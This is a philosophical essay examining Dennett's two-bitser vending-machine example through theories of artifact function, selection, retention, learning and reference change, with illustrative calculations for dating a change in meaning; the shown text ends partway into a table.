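Under the theory, the factory's plan also still exists, so an engineer with the American manual can justifiably say that the machine's function, relative to that plan, is to detect U.S. quarters. But nobody in Dennett's Panama is carrying out the American plan. Customers there are following the franchise-holder's label, and it seems natural to judge the machine's acceptances by the plan people are using, which favours QB.

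### Hammering a nail with a shoe

Someone who needs to hang a picture and has no hammer might pick up a shoe because it has a hard heel. She has selected the shoe for a capacity it already has, and she is right that it will work. But few people would say that the shoe is now for hammering. Anyone who thinks selection is enough to give the two-bitser a new function has to explain why it isn't enough here.

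The obvious difference is that she will soon put the shoe back on, whereas the franchise-holder means to leave the machine in Panama. But even long use may not give the machine a new function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, says that a fork used only to scrape burned food off pans is still a utensil for eating, and that clothespins remain clothespins in a house where people use them to close bags. On her account, a thing has a function only if people have selected its type for reproduction because of what it does. The franchise-holder reproduces nothing, so she would merely be using a two-bitser as a q-balber. Millikan similarly distinguishes having a function from functioning as something, as when a rock functions as a paperweight.

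Houkes and Vermaas want a theory to allow both a few lasting proper functions and accidental ones that are more temporary. Communication helps to separate them, since the franchise-holder, unlike the person who uses a shoe to hang a picture, has given other people a way of using the object. But this is a difference of degree. A shoe company could publish a leaflet on hanging pictures with its heels, and it isn't clear how many people would have to follow it before this became a proper function of the shoes.

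Even if Eaton is right about functions, Dennett could still be right about content. Suppose a family uses an egg timer in a board game to limit each player's turn. Its first ring already means that the player's turn is over. Nobody takes the ring as a false signal that the eggs are ready, or needs to settle whether the device is still an egg timer. A signal's meaning can apparently change as soon as the device is put to a new use, while the device's function stays the same.

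A sceptic may answer that the timer's ring means only "three minutes have passed" in both the kitchen and the game, and that people simply draw different conclusions from it. The corresponding claim about the two-bitser is that its accepting state has always meant something like "disc of this size and weight here now". Its meaning would then not have changed in Panama, but it would also be correct when it accepted a slug of the right size and weight, which almost nobody wants to say about a coin tester.

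### Makers, owners and customers

One owner's choice looks decisive in Dennett's story partly because nobody contests it. But an artifact's designer, maker and user can want different things. *Doing Things with Things*, a book on the design and use of everyday objects, separates these roles and argues that designers' intentions are not sufficient to give artifacts their functions.

Makers sometimes lose such disagreements. According to Eaton, Thomas Edison first saw his phonograph as a machine for dictation, teaching public speaking and recording the last words of the dying, among other things. Reproducing music was almost an afterthought, and he still resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. Artiga cites Post-it notes, whose inventor was trying to develop a very strong adhesive. Neither inventor's original purpose settles what the invention is for today. But in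 both cases a great many people adopted the new use, so the examples don't show that one owner can overrule a manufacturer on the first day of ownership.

Customers are a harder case for the selection answer. Suppose a man in Panama has a bag of K-slugs and chooses this machine over the others on the street because it accepts them. He has tested it, so his belief that it will accept them is justified, and he tells his friends how to get a free drink. He has selected the machine for a capacity, and he also seems to meet the three conditions on use plans. If his selection counted as much as the franchise-holder's, the machine would be correct to accept his slugs, yet accepting a slug is the standard example of a mistake.

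Artiga requires the agent to have some control over the object, so he cannot give the Eiffel Tower the function of a huge bird's nest just by deciding to in his living room. This doesn't clearly exclude the man with the slugs, since Artiga understands control broadly and the man can at least put things into the slot. Dennett's wording is more helpful because it gives weight to recognition by the "relevant authorities", those who could press the machine into service in a new role. The man with the slugs exploits the machine but can't decide where it stands, which coins the label specifies or whether a mechanic changes the tester. If the franchise-holder's choice counts because she has authority over such things, what the machine's states mean depends on social arrangements as well as on anyone's state of mind.

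Artiga notes that many warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use, so the factory might refuse to repair a machine that has been taking Panamanian coins. That refusal would depend on what the factory had promised its buyers, so the franchise-holder could lose the warranty dispute and still be right that her machine had correctly detected a quarter-balboa.

### Detecting coins or detecting discs

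It is also unclear what the franchise-holder selected the machine to detect. She could describe what she wanted as a detector of quarter-balboas or as a detector of discs with the right size, weight and metal.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a thing from selection *for* one of its features. The franchise-holder selected a machine that detects such discs, but she selected it for detecting quarter-balboas, as her response to a change in the currency would show. If Panama replaced the coin with a lighter one, she would want a tester that accepted the new coin. If the coin lost its value and people kept inserting the old discs, she would want the machine to reject them. Accepting a slug is therefore a mistake, even though the slug has every property the tester responds to.

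Dennett defends this reading of a detector with an example from biology. Many animals, from fish to humans, have a mechanism that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were church façades, the main source of such patterns in nature was another animal facing the viewer. Dennett therefore reads the signal as roughly "someone is looking at you". He thinks that describing it only as a signal of symmetry would leave out the mechanism's purpose, just as describing the coin tester only as a disc detector would leave out why anybody bought it.

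This works less well for finer distinctions. An animal that looks at a fish may be a predator, a rival or a mate, and Dennett doubts that there is a principled way to say which of these the signal means. The franchise-holder's reasons may be similarly indefinite. "It takes our coins" rules out slugs, but it doesn't settle what she thinks of U.S. quarters if she has never considered them. Dennett fills this gap by stipulating that they are unwelcome. A more ordinary owner might have selected the machine because it takes money, without any view about which country's.

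More than one person can be involved in selecting a machine. Suppose a clerk orders the two-bitser only because the diameter and weight it accepts match the figures on a list. The clerk selected it to detect discs of that size and weight, while his employer wanted it to detect quarter-balboas. The employer's reason seems to matter more, since it explains why the list existed. But this answer relies on the purposes behind the choice rather than the choice itself, and those purposes may be harder to identify.

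### The foolish franchise-holder

Later in the same chapter, Dennett casts doubt on his own answer. He has denied that the original creator has the last word on what a thing is for, and he considers giving that role to the people who later select and use it. He says they are as important a guide as the creator, but just as fallible. The franchise-holder's choice is one more event in the machine's history, and it needs interpretation as much as any other, because "this entrepreneur may be a fool".

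Suppose the new owner misreads a catalogue and orders a tester that accepts U.S. dimes and rejects quarter-balboas. If hoping for an effect is enough to give a machine its purpose, the tester is now for detecting quarter-balboas. Its accepting state means QB, and that state is wrong every time the tester accepts a dime. A defender of the selection answer can accept this, since the ghost detector's lamp was wrong every time too. But if customers happily pay for their drinks in dimes and she never notices, it seems strange to say that the machine has made thousands of mistakes about quarter-balboas.

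Or suppose she writes to her supplier for "machines that take quarters" without ever having considered whether she means American or Panamanian ones. Her intention then fits both Q and QB. We could look at the label she puts on the front or ask which coins she takes to the bank, but then we would be interpreting her intention from what she does. Her decision was supposed to settle what the machine's states mean, but it raises a smaller version of the same question.

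Dennett concludes that we often do better to ignore what people say and look at what the object is evidently good at, because the functions we attribute this way are more likely to remain useful to us. This is sensible advice about a useless watch that makes a superb paperweight, but it is less helpful with the two-bitser, which accepts quarters, quarter-balboas and K-slugs equally well. To favour QB, we also have to consider which of these abilities is useful in Panama.

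If we do that, however, the franchise-holder's decision no longer seems necessary. A machine that arrives by mistake is as useful for selling drinks on its first day as one she picked herself, so its debut should also count as a correct QB. Dennett says the debut means nothing. His two remarks fit together best if an owner's selection is usually good evidence for an interpretation, not a separate fact that creates the meaning. But then it is unclear why the meaning should begin when the owner selects the machine.

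### What adoption implies for the four machines

If adoption alone decides what the state means, the chosen machine is the easiest case. Its accepting state means QB when the first quarter-balboa drops, so the acceptance is correct. If someone later inserted a U.S. quarter, the machine would accept it by mistake.

On Dennett's view, the misrouted machine's first acceptances mean nothing, so they are neither correct nor mistaken. Once someone recognises that the machine is useful and keeps it for that purpose, the same coin produces a correct QB. She doesn't have to move or change anything. Artiga argues that deliberately leaving a thing alone can give it a function, as when someone lets plants grow in his garden to annoy an allergic neighbour. The earlier acceptances do not become correct in retrospect. It is less obvious that they meant nothing, since a new purpose can replace an old one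 without a gap. If the American owner is still looking for the machine and wants it back to take quarters, one could just as well say that its state means Q until somebody in Panama adopts it.

Nobody ever adopts the unnoticed machine, so even after it has spent years selling drinks for quarter-balboas, its accepting state still means nothing, or perhaps still means Q. The staff who refill it want it to sell drinks, but their routine isn't an unspoken adoption, because they treat every machine on their round the same way and none of them has selected this one for detecting quarter-balboas. If going along with a machine's work were enough to adopt it, adoption would be hard to tell apart from use.

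If the owner of the mixed-coin machine has deliberately chosen or kept it for use with both coins, we can sensibly say that its state means "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now". An owner who wouldn't mind either coin but has never thought about it hasn't made that choice.

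## Track record and the kinds of history that count

We have to decide what belongs in the machine's track record before we ask how long the record must be. The counter on Dennett's machine registers coins, but how often people use a thing in some way is a poor guide to what it is for. In a survey Eaton cites, people lost three of every ten paper clips and used only one in ten to hold papers together, which is still what paper clips are for. *Function and forethought in design* (Bamford 2021) describes how tenants in nineteenth-century New York stored household goods, dried their washing and slept on tenement fire escapes. Many of the fire escapes were useless in a fire, but their purpose was still to let people escape from one.

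Philosophers who appeal to history therefore look for past performance that explains something about the thing today. People may have copied a machine because earlier ones did a certain job. They may have kept a machine because it did the job, without copying it. Or the machine may have changed in response to how well it did the job. A two-bitser could work in Panama for thirty years with only one of these histories, or with none.

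### Copies of machines that worked

Ruth Millikan's direct proper functions come from copying. Roughly, a thing has F as its direct proper function under these conditions:

1. Earlier things of its kind did F.
2. Their doing F helps to explain why people, or natural processes, made more things like them.
3. The thing in question is one of the results.

Even a can opener with a bent blade meets them, since can openers exist today partly because earlier ones opened cans.

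Suppose the two-bitser was the thousandth made at the American factory, which kept making the model because earlier ones had accepted U.S. quarters. Then accepting U.S. quarters is its direct proper function. It is also its derived proper function, because the factory intended the machine to accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, direct and derived functions usually coincide in artifacts. They differ in Panama because a new owner can intend the machine for a new use but can't change which earlier machines it was copied from. Judged by its copying history alone, its accepting state still means Q.

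But if Panamanians saw how much money the relocated machines were making and ordered five hundred more, the new machines would exist because earlier ones had accepted quarter-balboas. On this criterion, their accepting state would mean QB, even if the factory built them from the same drawings. Eaton gives an example of a function changing in this way while the form stays the same. Breeders gave the Basset Hound long ears that trap scent, which helped it track small game. Americans have not hunted with these dogs for a long time, but breeders still select for long ears because people find them cute.

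A function that depends on ancestry passes to the copies and not back to the originals. On Millikan's definition, the relocated machine from which Panamanians learned what a two-bitser could do never acquires the new direct function. If it and one of the five hundred copies accepted the same coin, the copy would be correct and the older machine would be making a mistake.

Beth Preston's definition may avoid this result. As Bamford quotes it, an item has a proper function if producing the relevant effect helps explain how people used past items of its type, and if this use contributed to the reproduction of such items. Once the order for five hundred has gone through, the old machine belongs to a type with such a history. It could then share the new function, though it would have acquired it through an order placed elsewhere, without anyone touching the machine.

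But if a machine gets the new function just by belonging to the type, too many machines may get it. The same production line might supply both Panama and Ohio, and the factory might keep it open partly because of Panamanian orders. A machine delivered to Ohio would then also belong to a type reproduced partly for accepting quarter-balboas, but nobody would want to say that its state had come to mean QB.

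The philosopher Crawford Elder offers a way to distinguish the two groups. He holds that many artifacts, like many parts of organisms, belong to "copied kinds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three properties cluster in such a kind: a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function that comes from copying successful performers, and a historically proper placement. A cat's whiskers belong in a certain position on its body, and a floor lamp belongs among household furniture. Two-bitsers in American shops and their copies in Panamanian shops could therefore form two copied kinds with the same make-up. The first machine to reach Panama would be a misplaced member of the American kind.

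Elder also thinks that these facts are largely independent of what any maker wants. He writes that the history of copying behind an artisan's work "shapes his shaping". On his view, the people who ordered five hundred machines would not have to know why the earlier ones had earned so much. Preston rejects Millikan's derived functions because she thinks they arbitrarily favour the designer's intentions over the user's. So on Preston's view, the single machine has no new proper function, however carefully the franchise-holder chose it. It has only a "system function", the part it currently plays in the franchise-holder's business.

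### Whether copying can do without purposes

Bamford objects that theories of this sort leave out forethought. People copy a thing because they expect it to go on being useful. If a country is about to adopt the metric system, the past success of carpenters' rules marked in inches is no reason to make more of them. Similarly, if Panama announced that it would replace the quarter-balboa next January, buyers would stop ordering two-bitsers, although the machines' record would be as good as ever. Buyers' expectations seem to produce the copies, and past success seems to matter mainly as evidence for those expectations.

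The past is still relevant. A defender of copying can say that past success helps to explain why the buyers expected more success, just as the appeal of earlier dogs helps to explain why breeders go on selecting for long ears. But copying is now harder to present as an alternative to people's purposes, because what somebody wanted is much of the reason an artifact gets copied.

Copying is also an unreliable sign of success. Bamford mentions a facility in Sydney where drug users can inject safely. It may save lives, but that did not lead others to replicate it. Prisons spread in the nineteenth century although they failed to reform inmates as promised. And some artifacts, such as the Sydney Opera House, have a function although nobody meant to copy them. If only copying counted, a two-bitser that served Panama perfectly for thirty years would still be making mistakes about quarter-balboas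 because its owner could never afford another. Copying may well explain what a whole model of machine is for, but it is strange to wait for copying before deciding what one machine is for.

### Keeping a machine because of what it does

People can keep a machine in service because of what it does, even if they never make another. Karen Neander's definition of artifact function allows for this because it includes the purpose for which an agent "retained" a thing. But someone who retains a machine for a purpose has in effect adopted that purpose. History has a role of its own only if keeping the machine matters even when nobody has the relevant purpose in mind.

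Selected effects theories of biological function, such as Neander's, require a history of reproduction. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, thinks this requirement is arbitrary. On his view, a trait can also get its function from whatever it did that made it last longer than others in the same population. He calls this "differential retention".

Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses don't reproduce, but they can compete for the same target, and one can survive by displacing another. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they did not recover when the deprived eye could see again. The researchers inferred that the active connections had displaced the inactive ones,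 rather than the inactive ones withering from disuse, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both. According to Garson, a synapse that survives in this way acquires a new function, which is to do whatever caused it to survive.

Garson argues that retention should count as a source of functions for the same reasons that natural selection does. People accept natural selection because it explains why a trait is there, separates its function from its lucky side effects, and leaves room for malfunction. Retention does the same three things. He offers this as a theory of biological function and says that failing to cover artifacts would not count against it. Applying it to a vending machine therefore goes beyond what he claims, but his argument seems to carry over.

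Suppose a firm in Panama City owns sixty vending machines but has sites for only fifty. Every January, inspectors who know nothing about coin testers scrap the ten machines that earned least. Some machines reject quarter-balboas, so they earn almost nothing and the inspectors scrap them. The unnoticed machine is still in service because it accepts quarter-balboas, not because it hums. If its tester later jams, it will have stopped doing what kept the machine in service. By Garson's reasoning, the tester has acquired the function of accepting quarter-balboas, and its accepting state can now mean QB.

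Nobody adopted the machine in the sense that Dennett's answer requires. The inspectors wanted to keep machines that earned money, but they had no view about which coins this one should take. The tester responds to any disc with the right properties, but because the inspectors checked for money, they would have scrapped the machine if its box had been full of slugs. This history therefore favours "quarter-balboa here now" over "disc of this size and weight here now", even though the mechanism cannot distinguish a quarter-balboa from any other such disc.

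### Hard rocks and a frightening hornet

Retention may give functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it wears away. Artiga repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse in which a farmer doesn't kill a hornet because its buzzing frightens him. The buzzing keeps the hornet alive, but that doesn't make frightening farmers its function.

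Garson replies that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach wear away independently, so they don't form a population. Neither do a single hornet and a farmer, which aren't things of the same kind. Critics then proposed cases in which rocks do affect one another. Rocks in a pile grind against their neighbours, and each rock in a tumbler or rockfall can strike many others. In a later paper, Garson accepts that such cases satisfy his earlier conditions, and he says that answering one critic, Peter Schulte, adequately requires a substantive revision of the theory.

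The population requirement causes a different problem for the vending machine. Suppose the firm has room for all sixty machines, and the inspectors keep every machine whose takings exceed a fixed sum. One machine's success no longer affects another's chances, so the machines are like the rocks scattered on the beach. The unnoticed machine might accept the same coins and pass the same inspection as before, but under the requirement its accepting state would not acquire a new meaning. A shortage of floor space seems irrelevant to whether the machine classified a coin correctly.

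One could drop the competition requirement for artifacts. Artiga does this for copying, since he thinks his umbrella would have the same function if it were the only kind that had ever existed. But if we drop competition for retention as well, we need another reason to exclude the hornet. Perhaps it is enough that the vending machine is an artifact that people maintain as part of a business, though this answer again relies partly on people's purposes.

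Inspections, like prototype tests, can also rely on an existing standard. Bamford makes this point about prototype tests against the philosopher Françoise Longy, who claims that a prototype trigger for a car airbag acquires a function by winning a crash test. The same problem arises if an inspector drops a few quarter-balboas into the machine to see whether it is fit to keep, or if a mechanic uses them to check a repair. Both have already decided that the machine ought to accept those coins. The inspectors who look only at takings are a better case for retention, because they have a standard for earnings but none for coins.

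Even in that case, the old function doesn't obviously disappear. The machine came from a line of detectors of U.S. quarters, and it remains in service because it accepts quarter-balboas. Garson accepts that functions can conflict in this way. The brain's reward system, for example, might have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and also acquire, during a person's life, the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. He considers this an interesting consequence of the theory, not a problem for it.

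In Dennett's case, though, accepting a quarter-balboa could be a success by one function and a failure by the other, and we would still need a reason to let one function fix the content. Selected effects theories often base function on recent selection, which would eventually favour QB, but how soon depends on what counts as recent.

### Learning from results

Learning differs from the histories so far, which leave the machine unchanged, because past results change what the system does. Garson describes an animal that runs, jumps or pulls a lever more or less at random. Pulling the lever brings food, so the animal does it more often. The behaviour now has the function of producing food, even if no ancestor of the animal ever saw a lever. Millikan treats each pull as a copy of earlier ones. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that one disposition has outlasted its rivals, which would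 make this kind of learning another case of retention.

In his view, not every change that comes from experience creates a function. When one nerve cell often activates another, the connection between them can grow stronger without any competition. He says this process, known as Hebb's rule, can at most amplify functions that already exist.

The two-bitser doesn't learn. After more than a million coins, the only trace of them is the number on its counter, which doesn't affect what the tester accepts. But we can imagine a trainable tester that adjusts the range of weights and sizes it accepts whenever the person who empties the cash box finds an unwelcome coin and presses a button.

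The American philosopher Fred Dretske, who tried to explain meaning in terms of information, thought that learning could give a machine more than derived meaning. Roughly, he held that a state comes to represent something when learning gives it control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. He allowed that people could make an artifact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. So the accepting state of a tester that had learned to accept quarters might have meaning in its own right, while the same state in a new tester with identical settings would have only the meaning its makers gave it.

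One might object that training is a slow way of adopting the machine, because the person with the button decides which coins are unwelcome. But an experimenter who rewards a rat for pulling a lever also has purposes, and few people would conclude that hers are the only ones behind the rat's behaviour. The cases may differ because the rat itself needs the food, while a coin tester has no such stake in its own success.

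The tester can't distinguish quarter-balboas from U.S. quarters, so if a trainable tester arrived in Panama with the right settings for quarters, the feedback would have nothing to correct. If a new meaning requires the system to change, training in Panama would not produce one. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) suggests a broader view, on which a system's functions concern outcomes that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. If feedback that merely keeps a behaviour in place also counts as stabilising it, a trainable tester could come to mean QB in Panama without any change to its settings.

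Artificial neural networks are real trainable artifacts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world and not only its training text. They think this can happen when human preferences guide the training, and in limited domains even without it.

Engineers often train a network for one task and then retrain it for another, which is more like the case of the machine in Panama. Suppose a network has learned to pick out U.S. quarters in photographs, and its owners retrain it on quarter-balboas. If an internal state survives because it helps with the new coins, it can get its function from the retraining. If the owners use the old network on the new coins without retraining it, no new learning has taken place, and its first answer would still have the old content. It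 is less clear whether retraining counts as selection. Retraining usually adjusts the strengths of many connections a little at a time rather than choosing among competing alternatives, so it may not satisfy Garson's conditions even if it satisfies Shea's.

### Copying and intention together

Both history and people's purposes count in Artiga's two conditions, which are copying for an effect and the intention of an agent with control over the thing. He calls a function that meets both conditions a paradigm case, and one that meets only one a marginal case. An effect that meets neither is not a function. He borrows this distinction from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who applies it to populations that evolve by natural selection. Honeybees are a paradigm case of such a population, while sponges are a marginal one because they lack some of the relevant features. Artiga thinks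 there is only one concept of artifact function, just as there is only one concept of a population.

His examples fill all four places:

| Object and effect | Copied for the effect | Intended for the effect | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer driving nails | yes | yes | paradigm function |
| Amulet protecting against the evil eye | no | yes | marginal function |
| Totem pole strengthening a group | yes | no | marginal function |
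| Rock blocking the wind | no | no | no function |

Artiga calls the middle cases marginal because these functions explain less. We can infer a good deal about an umbrella's shape from what it is for, but almost nothing about how an amulet looks. If someone finds a seashell and uses it as a horn, this use may explain why the shell is on her shelf, but not why it exists or has its form. And when a function comes only from copying, the object's users may not know what the function is, as when members of a tribe have never thought of their totem pole as a way to hold the group together.

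The franchise-holder's two-bitser resembles the seashell. Her intention explains why the machine is in Panama, but its coin tester has its settings because somebody wanted to detect U.S. quarters. Accepting quarter-balboas is therefore a marginal function. It would become a paradigm function once people reproduced this type of machine because it accepted quarter-balboas. If they reordered the machine only because it earned well, without knowing which coins it took, the function would come from copying alone, as with the totem pole.

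This is a sensible description of a gradual change, but it doesn't settle what the accepting state means along the way. Artiga says a coin doesn't become a screwdriver when someone turns a screw with it, because its function as money is more paradigmatic. He doesn't apply this ranking to content, but if we did, the chosen machine's state would mean Q on the first day, because its makers intended the type to accept U.S. quarters and people copied it for that purpose. Dennett instead gives priority to the current owner's purpose. The idea of a paradigm case doesn't determine which priority is correct when the question is about a single coin.

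A lone machine that nobody copied or adopted is also a problem for the theory. Its accepting quarter-balboas would have the same status as a rock's blocking the wind, even if a firm's income depended on it. Artiga's condition mentions only reproduction, but he remarks that the standard examples of unintended functions involve effects that help explain why people maintained an object or practice. If the condition also covered maintenance, the lone machine could have at least a marginal function.

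### Four machines and their histories

The verdicts below assume that nobody orders more machines. The retention column describes each machine after it has been kept over rivals because of the coins it accepts. Artiga's theory does not itself assign content, so for that theory the table shows whether accepting quarter-balboas is a function.

| Machine | Copying | Retention | Artiga: accepting quarter-balboas |
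| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | Q | QB | marginal function from the start |
| Misrouted | Q | QB | marginal function once someone keeps it for this |
| Unnoticed | Q | QB | no function |
| Mixed-coin | Q | "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now" | marginal function if the owner intends it |

The table has no column for learning because the two-bitser cannot learn. Retention can make the state mean QB only if we also let the newer function take precedence over the machine's original function. When the machine receives its first coin in Panama, none of these histories has begun, so on a purely historical criterion the state still means Q in all four cases. This is least convincing for the chosen machine, because its owner bought it to make that sale.

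An account based on history explains the unnoticed machine better than one based on adoption alone, because retention can give the machine's state a new meaning even if no one has thought about quarter-balboas. If only adoption counted, the state could never gain that meaning, however long the machine worked. The misrouted machine's state could also come to mean QB before anyone noticed that the machine was useful, if the machine had already kept its place because of the coins it took.

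The meaning of the mixed-coin machine's state depends on which coins kept the machine in place. If it needed the takings from both kinds to stay, both belong in the explanation of why it is still there, and the state can mean "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now". But suppose that nine-tenths of the money came from quarter-balboas, and that those alone would have been enough to keep the machine there. One could then say that it stayed because it accepted quarter-balboas, and that the U.S. quarters were extra, or that it stayed because it accepted money, and the inspectors' records would be the same either way.

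## How long a track record must be

Dennett asked how long the machine has to work in Panama before it stops being a two-bitser. Even if we agree on which part of its history counts, no theory discussed so far specifies a length of time. Some philosophers think no amount of time would be enough. Bamford's reasoning about fire escapes implies that a two-bitser could take quarter-balboas for a century without becoming a q-balber. But if a new owner's decision settles the matter, the machine needs no track record.

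Anyone who thinks use itself can change the meaning needs a rule between these extremes. Philosophers have proposed roughly suitable rules for animal traits and place names, but all of them would need some adapting to date the change in meaning for a vending machine.

### What counts as recent

In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function depends on recent natural selection. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) sets out Godfrey-Smith's reasons. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. If the original selection fixed the function, feathers might turn out not to be for flying, and biologists would have to know about the very distant past to say what any trait was for.

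Applied to hearts, the definition that Schwartz quotes says roughly that their function is to pump blood if:

- hearts form a family, whose members are copies of earlier members;
- they are parts of real biological systems, such as animals;
- the copying passes on some property, such as a muscular structure;
- hearts exist now partly because earlier ones succeeded under selection in the recent past, by contributing to the fitness of the animals that had them; and
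- selection favoured them because they pumped blood, which they did through that property.

The definition doesn't specify how recent the selection has to be. This hardly matters in biology, for which it was written, because questions such as whether feathers are now for flight usually involve such long periods that any sensible cut-off gives the same answer.

The two-bitser isn't part of an animal, and nobody need ever copy it, so "success under selection" has to mean something like success in staying in service. The cut-off for what counts as "recent" then matters a great deal. The meaning could change within days if "recent" means the last week, but if it means the last twenty years, the American record will outweigh the Panamanian one for a decade.

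Schwartz objects on different grounds. Selection requires heritable differences that affect fitness, and a useful trait may have had no recent rivals, or may have beaten them for a reason unrelated to its use. He imagines a mutation that makes a bird's feathers worse for both flight and warmth, so that the mutants die of cold before they ever try to fly. The normal feathers persist, but not because of recent selection for flight. He therefore proposes a "Continuing Usefulness" account, on which an effect is a trait's function if selection once favoured the trait for that effect, perhaps long ago, and the effect has recently helped the trait's bearers survive and reproduce.

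Adapted to the two-bitser, Schwartz's account allows the old function to end before a new one begins. In Dennett's Panama, the machine is no longer useful for detecting U.S. quarters. It is useful for detecting quarter-balboas, but that isn't its function unless something has also selected it for doing so. If nobody ever compared the unnoticed machine with a rival, it would lose one function without gaining another, and its accepting state would mean nothing. Schwartz doesn't put a figure on "recently" either.

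According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Rosenberg divide a line of descent at the points where selection for an effect starts and stops. For a firm that scraps its ten worst-earning machines every January, the dividing point would be the first inspection that a machine in Panama survives because it accepts quarter-balboas. That date is definite, but the machine's states would take on their new meaning eleven months after a February arrival and only one month after a December arrival.

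### How long a useless trait survives

Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives the most careful answer to how far back we should look. He wants to distinguish working traits from vestiges, such as the reduced eyes of cave animals. Useless traits tend to shrink over generations because they take resources to produce, so he bases the length of the period on how long this shrinking would take.

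An "evolutionarily significant time period" for a trait is long enough that, given the mutation rate for the relevant genes and the population size, we would expect enough variants to have appeared for the trait to shrink significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness. A trait is a vestige relative to some function if, for such a period, it hasn't contributed to fitness by performing that function. Other things being equal, a population ten times as large produces the same number of new variants in about a tenth of the time, although a variant may take longer to spread through it. The same trait can therefore be a vestige in one population and not in another.

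Griffiths has a good reason for requiring time to pass before a trait loses its function. Otherwise functions would fluctuate with every temporary change in the environment. His wording also lets him call a useless trait a vestige when it has stayed intact only because the expected mutations happened not to occur.

He extends the idea to artifacts. Some features of classical stone architecture come from building in wood, and some Maori pendants are shaped like fish-hooks. These are vestiges because people stopped selecting them for their original function so long ago that they would have disappeared if they hadn't become decorative. For artifacts, the relevant period depends on how quickly people would get rid of a useless feature.

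A single machine has no mutation rate, and its coin tester won't shrink from disuse. But we can ask how long its owner would keep a tester that did nothing useful. The firm with the January inspections might keep it for about a year, and an owner who replaces machines only when they rust might keep it for fifteen. Two identical machines, one for each owner, could arrive in Panama on the same day and take the same coins, yet one would lose its old meaning about fourteen years before the other. Griffiths accepts a similar result for populations, where the rate of turnover helps explain why a trait is still there. That rate seems much less relevant to whether a machine has just made a mistake about a coin.

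His measure also dates only the end of the old function. A new one can begin earlier, as soon as selection for it helps explain why the trait has survived. Griffiths takes an example from Darwin. Some primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and the display later acquired the function of expressing anger. In humans only the expressive function remains. If the two-bitser's history has a similar middle stage, we need one date for when QB begins and another for when Q ends.

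### How Madagascar changed its bearer

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed his rule in 1973 to explain how a name can come to refer to something new without anyone deciding that it should. He was arguing against a theory associated with Saul Kripke, in which a name refers to whatever its first users gave it to, as long as everyone who learns the name intends to use it as the people they learned it from did.

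Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a simplified version of Evans's example. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it for the same place they did, but he came to believe that the place was an island. His readers repeated his mistake. Mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast and labelled it "Madagascar", and around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, came upon a real island that seemed to match. Nobody had meant to change what the name referred to, but today it refers to that island.

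Evans's rule is that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, objects that this gives unintuitive results in some cases, including those where the information comes from the wrong source. But the rule fits Madagascar well. Once most of what people associate with the name comes from the island, it names the island. In *Madagascar revisited* (2014), John Burgess puts the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. Since the rule leaves room for dispute about the century, we can't easily use it to find the month in which a vending machine's state changed its meaning.

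The two-bitser also has no body of information that could come from one source or another. Its counter shows how many coins it has accepted, but not which kind. The nearest equivalent to a dominant source is the kind of coin responsible for most of its useful acceptances, but using this changes the rule. People forget old stories about a place and learn new ones, so the balance of their information can shift without anyone having to weight it. The coins the machine took in its first year stay in its history permanently, so we have to decide how much they still count.

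Michaelson raises the same problem for Michael Devitt, who thinks that a name changes its reference once enough people use it while thinking of something else. He compares Devitt's theory to a voting scheme in which old uses of the name count against new ones, perhaps at a discount. He thinks Evans's theory needs something similar. If the discount is heavy, names change their bearers too easily, but if it is light, Dias's crew could live on the island for months and still be saying false things about the mainland whenever they said "Madagascar". Michaelson would rather do without such schemes, but their implications for the coins are still worth considering.

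### Dates for the two-bitser

The calculation below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed these rules for vending machines. Suppose that every welcome coin the machine accepts counts as one vote, that Q and QB are the only candidates, and that the machine is equally busy in both countries. A total of 1,435,792 coins in ten years is about 393 a day.

If the state's meaning depends on the majority of the machine's whole history, the state comes to mean QB after ten more years. If only the last year counts, its meaning changes after six months and about 72,000 quarter-balboas.

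We could also let old coins fade gradually, so that each loses half its weight every year. A coin then counts for a half after one year, a quarter after two and so on. The new coins catch up with the old ones at time

t = h × log2(2 − 2^(−T/h))

where h is the half-life, T is the length of the earlier service, and t is the time since the move. To see where this comes from, imagine first that the machine had been taking U.S. quarters forever, and call the total weight of those coins 1 on the day of the move. After one half-life in Panama their weight has dropped to 1/2, while the new coins have built up a weight of 1/2, so the two are equal. The real machine had only ten years of earlier service, so its old coins weigh slightly less and the new ones catch up slightly sooner. The term 2^(−T/h) makes that correction, and the logarithm converts the result into a number of half-lives. With a half-life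 of one year and ten years of service, the correction is 1/1024, and the answer is one year less about six hours.

Under this rule, the machine's meaning changes after at most one half-life, however long it spent in Ohio. If the half-life is very long, old coins count almost as much as new ones, so t approaches T and the rule again becomes a majority of the whole history.

A simple majority is itself only one choice. Someone might require nine-tenths of the vote before saying that the old meaning had gone:

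| Rule | QB has a simple majority after | QB has nine-tenths after |
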